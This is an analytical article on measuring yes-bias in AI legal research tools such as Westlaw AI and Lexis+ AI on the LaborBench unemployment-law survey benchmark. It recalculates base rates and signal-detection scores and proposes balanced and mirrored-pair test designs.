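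Ovcharov therefore ranked the models by macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each outcome. Under the always-yes formula, a model that always answers "granted" gets an F1 score of 2 × 0.61 ÷ 1.61, or 0.76, for that outcome and zero for the other five. The average is about 0.13, in line with the 12.7% that Ovcharov reports for this baseline. Nemotron scored 22.7%, the lowest of the seven large models. Nova Pro scored 39.4%, which rose to 43.8% when the prompt included three worked examples, the highest score in the test.

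These scores are rough because a program assigned the correct outcomes by searching for set phrases in the decisions. When Ovcharov had another AI model check 50 of these outcomes, it agreed with only 70% of them. Nemotron's tendency to answer "granted" also isn't necessarily affirmative bias. It may have favored "granted" because that is the most common outcome in court records, and the test included no set of cases in which "granted" was rare.

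Macro-F1 would also correct the main weakness of F1 on yes-or-no surveys. It averages the F1 score for yes with the F1 score for no, so correct no answers count. A tool that always answers yes gets zero on the second score, which halves its result. On the 24 exclusion questions, Westlaw AI's score would fall from 0.83 to 0.41.

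## Checking a score against the share of true answers

Comparisons with a tool that always answers yes or always answers no depend on the base rate. Neither paper on LaborBench states the base rate for the whole question set, but anyone who has a tool's accuracy, precision and recall can work it out.

### Recovering an unstated base rate

Every wrong answer is either a missed yes or a false positive. If *p* is the base rate, the missed yeses make up *p* × (1 − recall) of all questions. The correct yeses make up *p* × recall, and for each of them the tool also gives (1 − precision) ÷ precision false positives. The two kinds of mistake add up to the tool's error rate, so

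*p* = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

Westlaw AI has a precision of 50%, which means it gives one false positive for every correct yes. The bracket is therefore 0.09 + 0.91 = 1, and the base rate equals the error rate, 42%. The same calculation gives 43% for Lexis+ AI and 42% for both STARA and the earlier RAG systems. Rounding in the published scores could change the Westlaw AI figure by a percentage point or two.

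Hariri and Ho provide a better check, because they published scores to three decimal places for 17 combinations of language model and search method, including three with no search. The base rate calculated from these scores is between 41.8% and 42.6% for 16 of the combinations. The exception, at 40.6%, had much larger margins of error than the rest. Recall ranged from 11% to 90% across the combinations, so the base rates very likely agree because the questions were the same.

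The formula needs accuracy, precision and recall, all measured on the same questions. An F1 score can't replace accuracy, because it is calculated from precision and recall alone. The formula is also imprecise for very good tools, which make so few mistakes that rounding accuracy to the nearest percentage point can change the error rate by a large fraction.

### Three base rates for one test

Afane and colleagues give two other figures that imply a base rate. The always-yes row in their results table has an accuracy of 50%, which would be the base rate. Their introduction gives the same baseline an F1 score of 73%. For an always-yes tool, the base rate is F1 ÷ (2 − F1), so this score implies a base rate of about 57% (0.73 ÷ 1.27).

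The corrected answer key probably explains the 50%. STARA's uncorrected scores and its 181 apparent false positives imply that the original key had about 675 to 680 yeses among the 1,647 questions, or 41%. The reviewers decided that 135 of the 181 were omissions by the Labor Department. Counting those as yeses raises the total to between 810 and 815, or 49%. Starting from a base rate slightly above 42% would raise it to 51%. Applying the formula to STARA's corrected scores gives 48%, though rounding allows anything from 43% to 54%.

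If this is right, the table compares a baseline scored on the corrected key with commercial products scored on the original one. But someone may simply have entered 50% because a coin toss would get that score. Neither explanation accounts for the 57%, which would require about 130 yes answers beyond the corrections.

The STARA figures are also slightly inconsistent. The paper counts 69 missed yeses, but its percentages imply about 91. Using 69 would lower the original base rate to between 38% and 40% and the corrected one to between 46% and 48%. Because the other systems agree closely, 42% is the safer figure for the original key.

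The public data don't resolve the discrepancy. RegLab's listing on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, dates the last update of LaborBench to May 2, 2025, ten months before the corrections appeared. The description of an earlier version, RegLab's *UI_Survey*, gives the Labor Department's 2023 report as the source of the answers, so the released answer key seems to be uncorrected. Counting its yeses wouldn't give the base rate of the 2026 test either, because the yes-or-no supplement in RegLab's *ui_survey* has about 3,020 rows, nearly twice as many as the test used. Afane and colleagues could resolve the discrepancy by publishing the labels for their 1,647 questions.

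### What always saying no would score

The correct answer was yes for 42% of the questions, so a tool that always answered no would be right 58% of the time. Westlaw AI also scored 58%, while Lexis+ AI scored 64%.

Afane and colleagues call their always-yes baseline a "majority class classifier", meaning one that always gives the most common answer. But the most common answer in the original key is no. This makes Westlaw AI's 58% accuracy look better than it was, because it is well above the baseline's 50% but no higher than the accuracy of always answering no.

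This check has the opposite effect on F1. The paper concludes that both commercial products fell below the baseline on that measure. With a base rate of 42%, always answering yes gets an F1 score of 0.59, so the conclusion holds for Lexis+ AI, which scored 0.41, but not for Westlaw AI, which scored 0.64. Westlaw AI's result is only weak evidence in its favor, because F1 penalizes excess yes answers lightly.

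The base rate also makes it possible to calculate how often each tool said yes:

yes rate = *p* × recall ÷ precision

The last four columns of this table are calculated from the published scores with *p* at 42%. Rounding leaves roughly a point of uncertainty in most of them.

| System | Accuracy | Yes rate | Yes rate minus base rate | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No to every question | 58% | 0% | −42 points | 100% | 50% |
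| Westlaw AI | 58% | 76% | +34 points | 34% | 63% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 18% | −24 points | 91% | 60% |
| Earlier RAG systems | 66% | 60% | +18 points | 56% | 68% |
| STARA | 83% | 48% | +6 points | 80% | 84% |

Westlaw AI answered yes to about three in four questions, while the answer key had yes for about two in five. Lexis+ AI answered yes to fewer than one in five. The earlier RAG systems also answered yes too often, but their excess was about half that of Westlaw AI.

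Westlaw AI and the always-no tool have the same accuracy, but Westlaw AI's answers carry some information because it was more likely to say yes when yes was correct (91% of the time) than when it wasn't (66%). The always-no tool gives the same answer in both cases, so its answers carry no information.

### How much of the problem is the lean

Signal-detection theory separates a tool's sensitivity, which is its ability to distinguish yes questions from no questions, from its criterion, which is negative when the tool leans towards yes. Westlaw AI answered yes to 91% of the questions whose true answer was yes (its recall) and to 66% of those whose true answer was no. These rates convert to z-scores of 1.34 and 0.41. The sensitivity is their difference, 0.93, and the criterion is minus half their sum, −0.88.

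| System | Sensitivity | Criterion | Estimated accuracy without any lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 0.9 | −0.9 | 68% |
| Lexis+ AI | 0.8 | +0.9 | 65% |
| Earlier RAG systems | 1.0 | −0.4 | 70% |
| STARA | 2.0 | −0.1 | 84% |

By this measure, the two commercial products were about equally bad at distinguishing states that have a rule from states that don't, and one was biased toward "yes" about as much as the other was biased toward "no". The difference between 0.9 and 0.8 is too small to rank them, especially since a tool that misinterprets one type of question is likely to get it wrong for many states.

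The last column shows the estimated result if each tool kept its sensitivity but had a criterion of zero. Under the theory, such a tool gets the same proportion of yes questions and no questions right, and that proportion is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of half the sensitivity. Westlaw AI would rise from 58% to 68%, which is still 16 points behind STARA. Affirmative bias is Westlaw AI's most conspicuous fault, but most of its gap with STARA comes from weak discrimination, which changing its readiness to say yes would not fix.

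The theory behind these numbers assumes that the evidence for yes questions and the evidence for no questions form two bell curves of equal width. It also treats 40 quite different question types as one task. On voluntary payments alone, Westlaw AI's sensitivity was only about 0.5. On the alternative base period, it answered yes for every state outside the Labor Department's list, and a rate of 100% converts to infinity, so the formula produces no usable figure. The pooled numbers are good enough to show that the two products lean in opposite directions, but not to predict how either one will handle a particular question.

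### When the answer key is wrong

All these calculations treat the Labor Department's answers as correct, but the review of STARA showed that many weren't. The 135 confirmed omissions are about 14% of all the "no" answers in the original key. Some of Westlaw AI's 596 apparent false positives must therefore have been right, which could change the finding of bias if there were enough of them.

Afane and colleagues checked Westlaw AI's apparent false positives on five question types.

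| Question type | Apparent false positives checked | Found to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employment assistance | 14 | 3 |
| Deducting food-stamp debts | 21 | 1 |
| Alternative base period | 12 | 1 |
| Benefits based on several quarters' wages | 21 | 6 |
| Voluntary payments | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 84 | 11 |

The one correct answer on the alternative base period is the disputed Missouri entry, so the total number correct may be 10. Either way, about one in eight was correct. If the same share held for all 596, Westlaw AI would have about 78 more correct answers than its score shows.

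Afane and colleagues compare Westlaw AI's results in the first three rows, where 5 of 47 were correct, with STARA's 7 of 9, and conclude that Westlaw AI's errors mostly reflect bad reasoning. The conclusion is sound, but the percentages understate how well Westlaw AI found what the department had missed. On those three questions, it found five omissions to STARA's seven, but it also made 42 real mistakes to STARA's two.

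The sample may also understate how often Westlaw AI was right. The department's omissions cluster in certain subjects, and the largest group concerns waivers of overpayments, a subject not covered by the five question types. STARA found omissions for 16 states on how retirement payments affect benefits and for 12 on alcohol and drugs. A tool that answers yes to nearly every question would have been right about most of those states.

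The most favorable assumption for Westlaw AI is that it answered yes to all 135 omissions that STARA found. The next table compares that case with the published key and the estimate from the sample. The table is based on the assumptions that Westlaw AI answered about 1,560 questions, the number that best fits its scores, and that these included all 135 omissions.

| | Original key | One in eight false positives correct | All 135 omissions found |
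|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 42% | 51% | 51% |
| Westlaw AI's yes rate | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| False positives | 596 | 518 | 461 |
| Accuracy | 58% | 59% | 67% |
| Criterion | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

Correcting the answer key could raise Westlaw AI's accuracy by as much as nine points, but it hardly changes the evidence of a bias toward yes. The tool's yes rate doesn't depend on the key, and it is still about 26 points above the corrected base rate. The gap would close only if the original key had missed about 540 yeses, four times as many as the reviewers found, which would mean that roughly six in ten of the department's noes were wrong.

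STARA's small surplus of yeses, by contrast, disappears, because its yes rate of 47% or 48% is above the original base rate but slightly below the corrected one.

The corrected key also has weaknesses. The reviewers did not systematically recheck states for which both STARA and the department had answered no, so further omissions could remain. They also had to decide how broadly to read each question. They counted Minnesota as having self-employment assistance because its CLIMB program works in much the same way, although it covers people in entrepreneurial training. They counted Colorado as allowing a part-time work search because it makes an exception for people with a documented medical impairment. Both decisions are reasonable, but a stricter reader could change some answers back to the department's original no. A fair comparison would need the same reviewers to apply the same standard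 to every tool's answers, ideally without knowing which tool gave them.

One of the paper's examples of the bias is doubtful. According to the paper, Westlaw AI wrongly answered yes for 41 states when asked whether they depart from the federal definition of an employer. But about half of states use the federal definition, according to the Labor Department's introduction to its table on the subject, which RegLab reproduces in its description of the data. If about 25 states use another definition, at least 16 of the 41 yeses must have been right. Westlaw AI's accuracy on this question would then be between 32% and 68%, whereas the paper's sentence, taken literally, implies at most 18%. The tool still answered yes far too often, giving 41 yeses when the correct number was about 25.

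### What one answer is worth to a reader

A lawyer looking at a finished survey wants to know how likely each answer is to be right. For a yes, that probability is the tool's precision, which depends on how common the rule is:

chance that a yes is right = *p* × recall ÷ [*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

Similarly, the chance that a no is right equals the number of correct noes divided by the total of correct noes and missed yeses. This table applies each product's overall rates to three base rates. The lowest matches self-employment assistance, and the highest matches the alternative base period.

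| Base rate | Westlaw AI says yes: chance it is right | Westlaw AI says no: chance it is right | Lexis+ AI says yes: chance it is right | Lexis+ AI says no: chance it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 94% | 43% | 84% |
| 42% | 50% | 84% | 69% | 64% |
| 76% | 81% | 54% | 91% | 29% |

A lawyer who knew only that 76% of states have the rule could already be 76% sure that any one of them has it. A yes from Westlaw AI raised that to the 81% in the bottom row, a gain of five points. When 20% of states have the rule, a yes added six points. In both cases, a yes multiplied the odds that a state has the rule by about 1.4 (0.91 ÷ 0.66), which is weak evidence.

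Westlaw AI's noes were much more informative than its yeses. It rarely said no when the correct answer was yes, so a no divided the odds that the state has the rule by almost four. Lexis+ AI's yeses were more informative than its noes. A yes tripled the odds, while a no reduced them by only about a fifth. Someone with access to both products could reasonably give some weight to a no from Westlaw AI or a yes from Lexis+ AI, and very little to the opposite answers, but would still need to read the statute.

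Real question types don't follow these averages exactly. On the alternative base period, only 76% of Westlaw AI's yes answers matched the department's list, no more than the share of all states on the list. On self-employment assistance, the paper doesn't give the exact number of listed states Westlaw AI found, but it was more than the six out of ten that Lexis+ AI found. Westlaw AI also answered yes for 14 states not on the list, so between 33% and 42% of its yes answers matched, above the predicted 26%.

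### Correcting a count of yes answers

Some users care less about individual states than about how many states have a rule. A scholar might want to know how many states allow voluntary payments, and a trade association might want to say that most states already have a certain rule. If a tool's error rates are known, it seems possible to correct its count without checking any statutes. Epidemiologists make a similar correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

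A tool's yes rate combines correct yeses and false positives:

yes rate = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives the corrected share:

*p* = (yes rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Westlaw AI answered yes for 40 of the 50 states on voluntary payments, a yes rate of 80%. With recall of 0.91 and specificity of 0.34, the numerator is about 0.14 (0.80 + 0.34 − 1) and the denominator is about 0.25 (0.91 + 0.34 − 1). Dividing them gives 56%, or 28 states, the same number as on the Labor Department's list.

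That result is a fluke. The table shows the same correction on two other questions, and on STARA's counts as well.

| Question | States on the department's list | Westlaw AI: yes answers | Westlaw AI: corrected count | STARA: yes answers | STARA: corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary payments | 28 | 40 | 28 | 25 | 22 |
| Alternative base period | 38 | 49 | 64 | 37 | 40 |
| Self-employment assistance | 10 | 21 to 24 | −48 to −36 | 14 | 6 |

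For Westlaw AI, the formula gives impossible estimates. It puts the number of states with an alternative base period at 64, when there are only 50 states, and the number with self-employment assistance below zero.

For Westlaw AI, recall and specificity add up to about 1.25, so the formula divides by about 0.25, and each extra yes moves the corrected count by about four states. Even if the tool's overall error rates applied perfectly to a question where 28 states have the rule, chance alone would typically move the estimate by about 11 states in either direction. For a tool that always answers yes, recall is 1 and specificity is 0, so the formula divides by zero. The true count can't be recovered from such a tool's answers, because its yes rate would be 100% whatever the law was.

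Besides chance, error comes from the formula's assumption that a tool's average error rates hold for each question, which they clearly don't. Across the benchmark, Westlaw AI wrongly answered yes for an average of 66% of the states without a rule, but the figure was 100% for the alternative base period and 35% for self-employment assistance. When the formula divides by 0.25, differences that large make its result unreliable.

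The correction works best for tools that need little correction, such as STARA. STARA's corrected counts are at least possible, because the formula divides by 0.67 and so multiplies errors by only one and a half. But on two of the three questions, its raw counts of 37 and 25 were closer to the department's totals than its corrected counts were. On the third, the department's original list had 10 states, so the raw count of 14 was four too high and the corrected count of 6 was four too low. The reviewers then confirmed five more states, which raises the true total to 15 and makes the raw count much closer.

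A scholar who needs a reliable total would do better to check a random sample of states by hand, including some for which the tool answered no. Those checks would measure the tool's error rates on that specific question, which the benchmark's averages can't. But with only fifty states, checking enough for a stable estimate may take nearly as long as checking them all.

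## Building question sets that expose the bias

A question set can conceal a tool's bias towards yes if many of the correct answers are yes, and detecting the bias afterwards takes some arithmetic. Someone building a new test can avoid this by choosing questions so that favouring yes doesn't raise the tool's score.

### Equal numbers of yeses and noes for each question

Balancing the set as a whole isn't enough. The Labor Department lists 38 states with an alternative base period and ten with self-employment assistance, so asking about both in all fifty states gives 48 yeses out of 100 answers. A tool that answered yes to every question about alternative base periods and no to every question about self-employment assistance would score 78% without knowing any state's law.

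Each question therefore needs as many yes states as no states. In this example, that means 12 of each for the alternative base period and ten of each for self-employment assistance, which cuts the score for always answering yes to 50% but leaves 56 of the 100 answers unused. Luo and colleagues only partly balanced their set, keeping about two yeses per no, so always answering yes would still have scored about 67%.

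A balanced set also needs a measure that doesn't favor one answer. *JBE-QA* (2025) contains 3,464 true-or-false items from the Japanese bar exam, of which 47.6% are true. It scores models by F1, which gives about 0.64 to a model that always answers "true" and zero to one that always answers "false". Balanced accuracy, the measure LegalBench uses, gives both models 50%.

### False items that almost qualify

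The false items, those whose correct answer is no, have to be hard enough that a biased tool could wrongly answer yes. In Hazy Research's *learned hands housing*, a LegalBench task with 4,500 samples, a model decides whether a person's post raises a housing issue. The task is balanced, but its false items are random posts on other topics, so a model could do well just by detecting words like "landlord". A survey tool has a harder task, because nearly every state has some law on the subject.

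Better false items are near misses, states with a similar rule but not the one in question. Three of Westlaw AI's errors provide examples.

| Question | State where the answer is no | Similar law that could mislead a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an alternative base period? | Kentucky | An extended base period for people who could not work |
| Can food-stamp debts be deducted from benefits? | Alaska | Deductions for child support |
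| Do weekly benefits depend on several quarters' wages? | Iowa | A test of total wages that decides who qualifies |

To find more, a lawyer can look up the closest provision in each state that the answer key marks as a no, and confirm that it doesn't contain the rule. That check also catches mistakes in the key, like the Labor Department's omissions. The lawyer should choose the items before running any tool, because a set built from Westlaw AI's known errors would make Westlaw AI look worse than its rivals even if they were equally biased.

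Easy questions are of little use because a bias shows mainly on close calls, as Huang found with moral dilemmas. Gemini 3 Flash looked almost neutral on some measures, but only three of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it, and Huang's analysis suggested two large, opposing biases. GPT-5.4-mini with its reasoning switched off also looked neutral, but 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it, so its result was better evidence of neutrality.

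### Mirrored pairs

A mirrored pair asks about the same law twice, with wordings chosen so that exactly one answer should be yes. Iowa bases a claimant's weekly benefit on wages in the highest-earning quarter, which allows this pair:

- Does Iowa calculate a claimant's weekly unemployment benefit from wages in more than one quarter? (No)
- Does Iowa calculate a claimant's weekly unemployment benefit from wages in one quarter only? (Yes)

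The tool gets a point only if both answers are right. A tool that always gives the same answer, whether yes or no, scores 0%. A tool that ignores the question and answers yes at random with probability *y* gets both right with probability *y*(1 − *y*), which is 25% for a coin toss and 9% for a tool that says yes 90% of the time.

The wrong answers are informative too.

| "More than one quarter?" | "One quarter only?" | What the pair suggests |
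|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The tool read the law correctly |
| Yes | Yes | It leans towards yes |
| No | No | It leans towards no |
| Yes | No | It misread the law but answered consistently |

Westlaw AI wrongly answered yes to a question like the first one, citing Iowa's rule on who qualifies. Nobody asked it the second question. A second yes would have suggested a bias toward yes, while a no would have made the mistake look like a simple misreading.

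A single pair is weak evidence of bias, because a tool that guesses can produce any of the four results. Over many pairs, the share answered yes-yes minus the share answered no-no measures the tool's lean toward yes. Half of that difference equals the tool's yes rate minus the base rate, which is always 50% in a set of mirrored pairs.

### Where legal opposites fail

Many legal questions don't have a clean opposite. The problem is worst when statutes are silent. If no Alaska statute mentions deducting food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits, the literal answer is no to both "Does Alaska law allow food-stamp debts to be deducted from unemployment benefits?" and "Does Alaska law prohibit it?" A tool that answered both correctly would fail a test that requires opposite answers.

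The second question could instead ask whether Alaska law lacks any provision that authorizes the deduction. That is a true opposite of the first question, but its negative wording could confuse a model, much as the word "disagree" seems to have confused Gemma in Braun's test. A model could then fail the pair because of the wording rather than an affirmative bias.

Exceptions in the law can make the answers to two opposite questions both yes. Colorado generally requires claimants to look for full-time work, but it lets those with a documented medical impairment look for part-time work only. A tool could therefore correctly answer yes when asked whether Colorado allows a part-time search and when asked whether it requires a full-time one. Asking whether the state allows "any claimant" to search part-time and whether it requires "every claimant" to search full-time fixes this, but makes the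 questions less natural.

Questions about discretionary powers can also be ambiguous. If a statute says that an agency "may" forgive an overpayment, the question "Does the state forgive overpayments?" has no clear answer. It's better to ask whether the law allows the agency to forgive them. Even then, two lawyers should independently answer both questions in every pair, and the tester should drop any pair on which they disagree.

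When a question has no workable opposite, a tester can ask it about two states whose rules differ. For example, Alabama allows the food-stamp deduction and Alaska doesn't, so the correct answer is yes for Alabama and no for Alaska. Westlaw AI answered yes for both. As with opposite wordings, a tool that always gives the same answer gets both questions right in 0% of pairs, and a coin toss does so in 25%. Pairing states also avoids negatively worded questions.

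Pairs can be scored from published results. If every yes state is paired with every no state, the share of pairs in which a tool gets both states right is its recall multiplied by its specificity. These scores are calculated from the counts that Afane and colleagues report, using the Labor Department's original lists and assuming a scored answer for all fifty states.

| Tool | Alternative base period: pairs right | Voluntary payments: pairs right |
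|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 25% | 25% |
| Westlaw AI | 0% | 23% |
| Lexis+ AI | 26% | 29% |
| STARA | 77% | 82% |

Westlaw AI scored 74% in plain accuracy on the alternative base period question. But neither commercial product did much better than flipping a coin on either question when scored by pairs.

### Changing one thing at a time

Mirrored pairs can show that a tool favors "yes" answers, but not why. To find the cause, a tester can rerun the questions, changing one feature each time.

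| What changes | What a change in the answers points to |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the same query runs twice | Random variation, the yardstick for every other row |
| The wording, to its legal opposite | A lean towards yes or no |
| The order, from "TRUE or FALSE" to "FALSE or TRUE" | A preference for the first or last option |
| The labels, from "TRUE" and "FALSE" to "A" and "B" | A preference for a particular word |
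| The query mode, from all states to one or a few | States dropped from long surveys |
| The length of the query | Missing definitions |

As in Huang's experiment, "A" should mean yes in half of the queries and no in the other half.

The effect of order needs a short calculation, adapted from Huang's. The pull towards yes is

pull = yes rate on the original questions + yes rate on their mirrors − 100%

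The pull toward "yes" is zero for a tool that answers consistently and 100% for one that always says yes. Suppose the pull is 40% when the prompt lists "yes" first and 20% when it lists "no" first. Half the difference, 10 points, is the effect of the order of the options. The average, 30%, is the pull when the order is balanced.

That remainder still mixes a tendency to favor the word "yes" itself with a tendency to affirm. Only neutral labels can separate the two, as they did for GPT-5.6 Luna.

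Changing one feature at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of features, such as a position effect that appears only with certain labels. A fully crossed design includes every combination, so two wordings, two orders and two query modes give eight versions of each question.

Comparisons like these need a paired test, such as McNemar's, which Braun used to compare wordings. It uses only the answers that changed, and tests whether they changed mostly in one direction. Of Lexis+ AI's 12 changes between query modes, eight went from False to True. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 39% of the time, so those 24 questions don't establish that the all-states mode pushes answers towards no.

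Nobody seems to have published mirrored pairs or a crossed test for Westlaw AI or Lexis+ AI. Afane and colleagues suggest that the companies should publish more rigorous evaluations to support their marketing. Thomson Reuters advises leaving instructions out of CoCounsel survey queries, which could rule out changing the order or labels there, but any survey tool should be able to handle opposite wordings, repeated queries and different numbers of states.

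### A model that fell 29 points

Balancing the classes in a test set can change a model's score considerably. In *LegalBench-BR*, Carvalho Neto (2026) asked models to sort appeals from the state court of Santa Catarina, Brazil, into civil, consumer, tax, administrative and criminal law. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, scored 94.5% on a test set in which 78% of the cases were civil, but 65.7% on a new set with 21 cases from each area.

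The balanced set exposed a bias toward answering "civil". The model labeled 38% of the cases civil when only 20% were, and recognized almost none of the administrative ones. Carvalho Neto concludes that the 29-point drop is "entirely attributable" to removing the shortcut of answering "civil".

The published figures don't support the claim that the 29-point drop came entirely from equalizing the classes. On the balanced set, the model got about 81% of the civil cases right and 62% of the others. At those rates, it would have scored about 77% on the old set, where 78% of the cases were civil (0.78 × 81% + 0.22 × 62%). Equalizing the classes therefore accounts for roughly 11 of the 29 points. Small samples can't easily explain the rest, because even a model that got every civil case right and 62% of the others would have scored only about 92% on the old set, which is still below the actual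 score.

The new test probably had different and harder cases as well as a different mix. Carvalho Neto found that 97% of the first 2,000 cases came from commercial-law chambers, and then collected 1,454 more from other chambers and subjects. The labels are also a problem, because Claude 3.5 Haiku produced the first version of them and fixed rules later changed only 196 of the 3,105, or 6.3%. If Haiku simply repeated its original labels, it would agree with about 94% of the final ones, which is suspiciously close to 94.5%.

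The form of the question may also have mattered. About 15% of the collection, or some 466 cases, is administrative law, and the rules changed only 196 labels in total. The model must therefore have labeled at least 270 of those cases correctly while preparing the data, when the prompt asked for a short justification. In the test, which allowed only a one-word answer, it missed nearly all of them.

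### Housing law as a second field

A test of survey tools should also cover more than unemployment law. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha et al., 2025) introduces Housing Statute QA, a set of 6,853 yes-or-no questions about state housing law as of 2021. The answers come from a database of eviction laws for which legally trained researchers looked up each state's rules.

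Some of the original questions were multiple choice, and Zheng and colleagues turned each option into its own question. "What types of landlord does the state's eviction law explicitly regulate?" became separate questions about residential landlords, corporate landlords, mobile-home landlords and so on. This is an easy way to get near misses. If a state regulates only residential landlords, the statute cited for the original question is on the right subject, but the answer for floating-home landlords is no.

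The set is weaker on questions where the answer is no because a state has no law on the subject. The main version has 6,853 questions, each with a supporting statute, and a larger version has 9,297. Where a state has no law, there may be no statute to cite, so the main version probably leaves out many of the no answers that are hardest for survey tools.

Neither the paper nor RegLab's *HousingQA*, the public listing for the data, gives the share of yes answers, although anyone could count them in the released file. Without that share, these accuracy scores are hard to interpret.

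| What the model was given | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 58.8% | 48.2% |
| A statute found by the same search method | 69.0% | 71.7% |
| The correct statute | 75.3% | 78.0% |

Whatever the balance of yes and no answers, either always answering yes or always answering no must score at least 50%, so GPT-4o mini working from memory did worse than the better of those two strategies. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. But even when given the correct statute, these two got more than a fifth of the answers wrong, which limits what better searching could have achieved.

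Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, use a measure that removes the bias from scores on this data. For each question, they rank the states by the probability the model gives to yes. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen state where the correct answer is yes ranks above a randomly chosen state where it is no. Favoring yes equally in every state doesn't change the score, because the order stays the same. They chose this measure after finding that a general shift towards yes or no otherwise dominated the results.

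Before any extra training, two open models scored between 0.51 and 0.56, where 0.5 means no ability to tell the states apart. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, scored low partly by design, because the researchers had kept only questions on which it was unsure. Commercial survey tools don't reveal their probabilities, so pairing states is the nearest substitute for this score.

Heimann and Jacob also counted 226 distinct questions in the set, of which 183 have answers that vary by state. The other 43 can't show whether a tool distinguishes between states, so a balanced test would drop them.

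### How many questions a test needs

Westlaw AI answered yes to all seven false items in the 24-question test, but seven items are too few to estimate its specificity precisely. A tool with true specificity *s* would get all seven wrong with probability (1 − *s*)⁷, which falls to 5% when *s* is about 35%. The result is therefore compatible with any specificity up to roughly 35%. If the test had included 29 false items and the tool had answered yes to all of them, that limit would be about 10%.

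Estimating specificity to within ten percentage points takes more. The standard formula for 95% confidence is

*n* = 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*) ÷ 0.10²

Specificity is the share of questions with a correct answer of "no" that the tool answers correctly. Estimating it to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 96 of these questions in the worst case, which is a specificity of 50%. A margin of five points requires about 384. Estimating recall, the equivalent share for questions with a correct answer of "yes", to the same precision requires the same number of "yes" questions.

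Small tests can produce meaningless rankings. *Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (2026) compares ways of getting a model to cite Ontario's tenancy law, and its main test has 27 questions. The best system scored 48% and the next 44%, a difference of one question. The researchers had also picked the winning setup on those same 27 questions, which they acknowledge biases its score upwards.

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same rule or statute aren't. A tool that confuses extended and alternative base periods will probably do so in several states. Questions about one state can share definitions, so a single misreading can make several answers wrong. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a test on tenancy law in New South Wales, groups questions from the same legal issue into families and never splits a family between training and test data. Huang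 likewise treats each dilemma as the unit of evidence, so 1.35 million answers count as at most 18 independent cases.

A common formula shows how much this matters. If a test has *n* false items, with *m* for each type of question, they are worth

*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent items, where ρ measures how similar a tool's results are within a type. It's zero if the type makes no difference and 1 if a tool gets every state right or every state wrong. Westlaw AI wrongly said yes for 100% of the no states on the alternative base period, 73% on voluntary payments and 35% on self-employment assistance. Those three results suggest a ρ of about 0.3, although three types are too few for a firm estimate.

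At that value, 96 false items spread over eight question types give only as much information as about 22 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from ten points to 21. Adding question types helps more than adding states. With 40 types, as in the 2026 test, six near-miss states per type would be enough, for a total of 240 false items. Adding 240 true items and a mirrored version of every question would bring the total to 960 answers. A tool that surveys all states at once could produce them in 80 queries, which would take far less time than checking the law.

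The same reasoning applies to the main result, Westlaw AI's specificity of 34%. That figure comes from about 900 false items in 40 types, which give roughly as much information as 120 independent items. The margin of error is therefore around nine points either way, and the tool's surplus of yeses is far too large to be due to chance.

### Getting back to a realistic mix

A vendor could object that lawyers don't ask equal numbers of yes and no questions, and that near misses make a test artificially hard. It's a fair objection to quoting a balanced score as though it predicted everyday accuracy. The remedy is to report recall and specificity separately and then reweight them to the mix of questions a user expects. For a tool with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 50%, the results would be:

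| Expected base rate | Accuracy | Chance that a yes is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | 31% |
| 42% | 67% | 57% |
| 76% | 80% | 85% |

A lawyer running a survey usually doesn't know how many states have the rule, so a range like this is more useful than a single figure. If customers mostly ask about laws that exist, as Thomson Reuters has suggested about users of its research tool, the bottom row applies.

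A tester who reweights by base rate still has to adjust for the difficulty of the false items. Suppose the same tool gets 50% of near misses right but 90% of easier noes. If half the noes in real work are near misses, its specificity in that work is 70%, and its accuracy at a base rate of 42% rises from 67% to 78%. To make this adjustment, the tester has to include some randomly chosen noes, score them separately and estimate how common near misses are. In unemployment law, near misses probably make up most of the noes.
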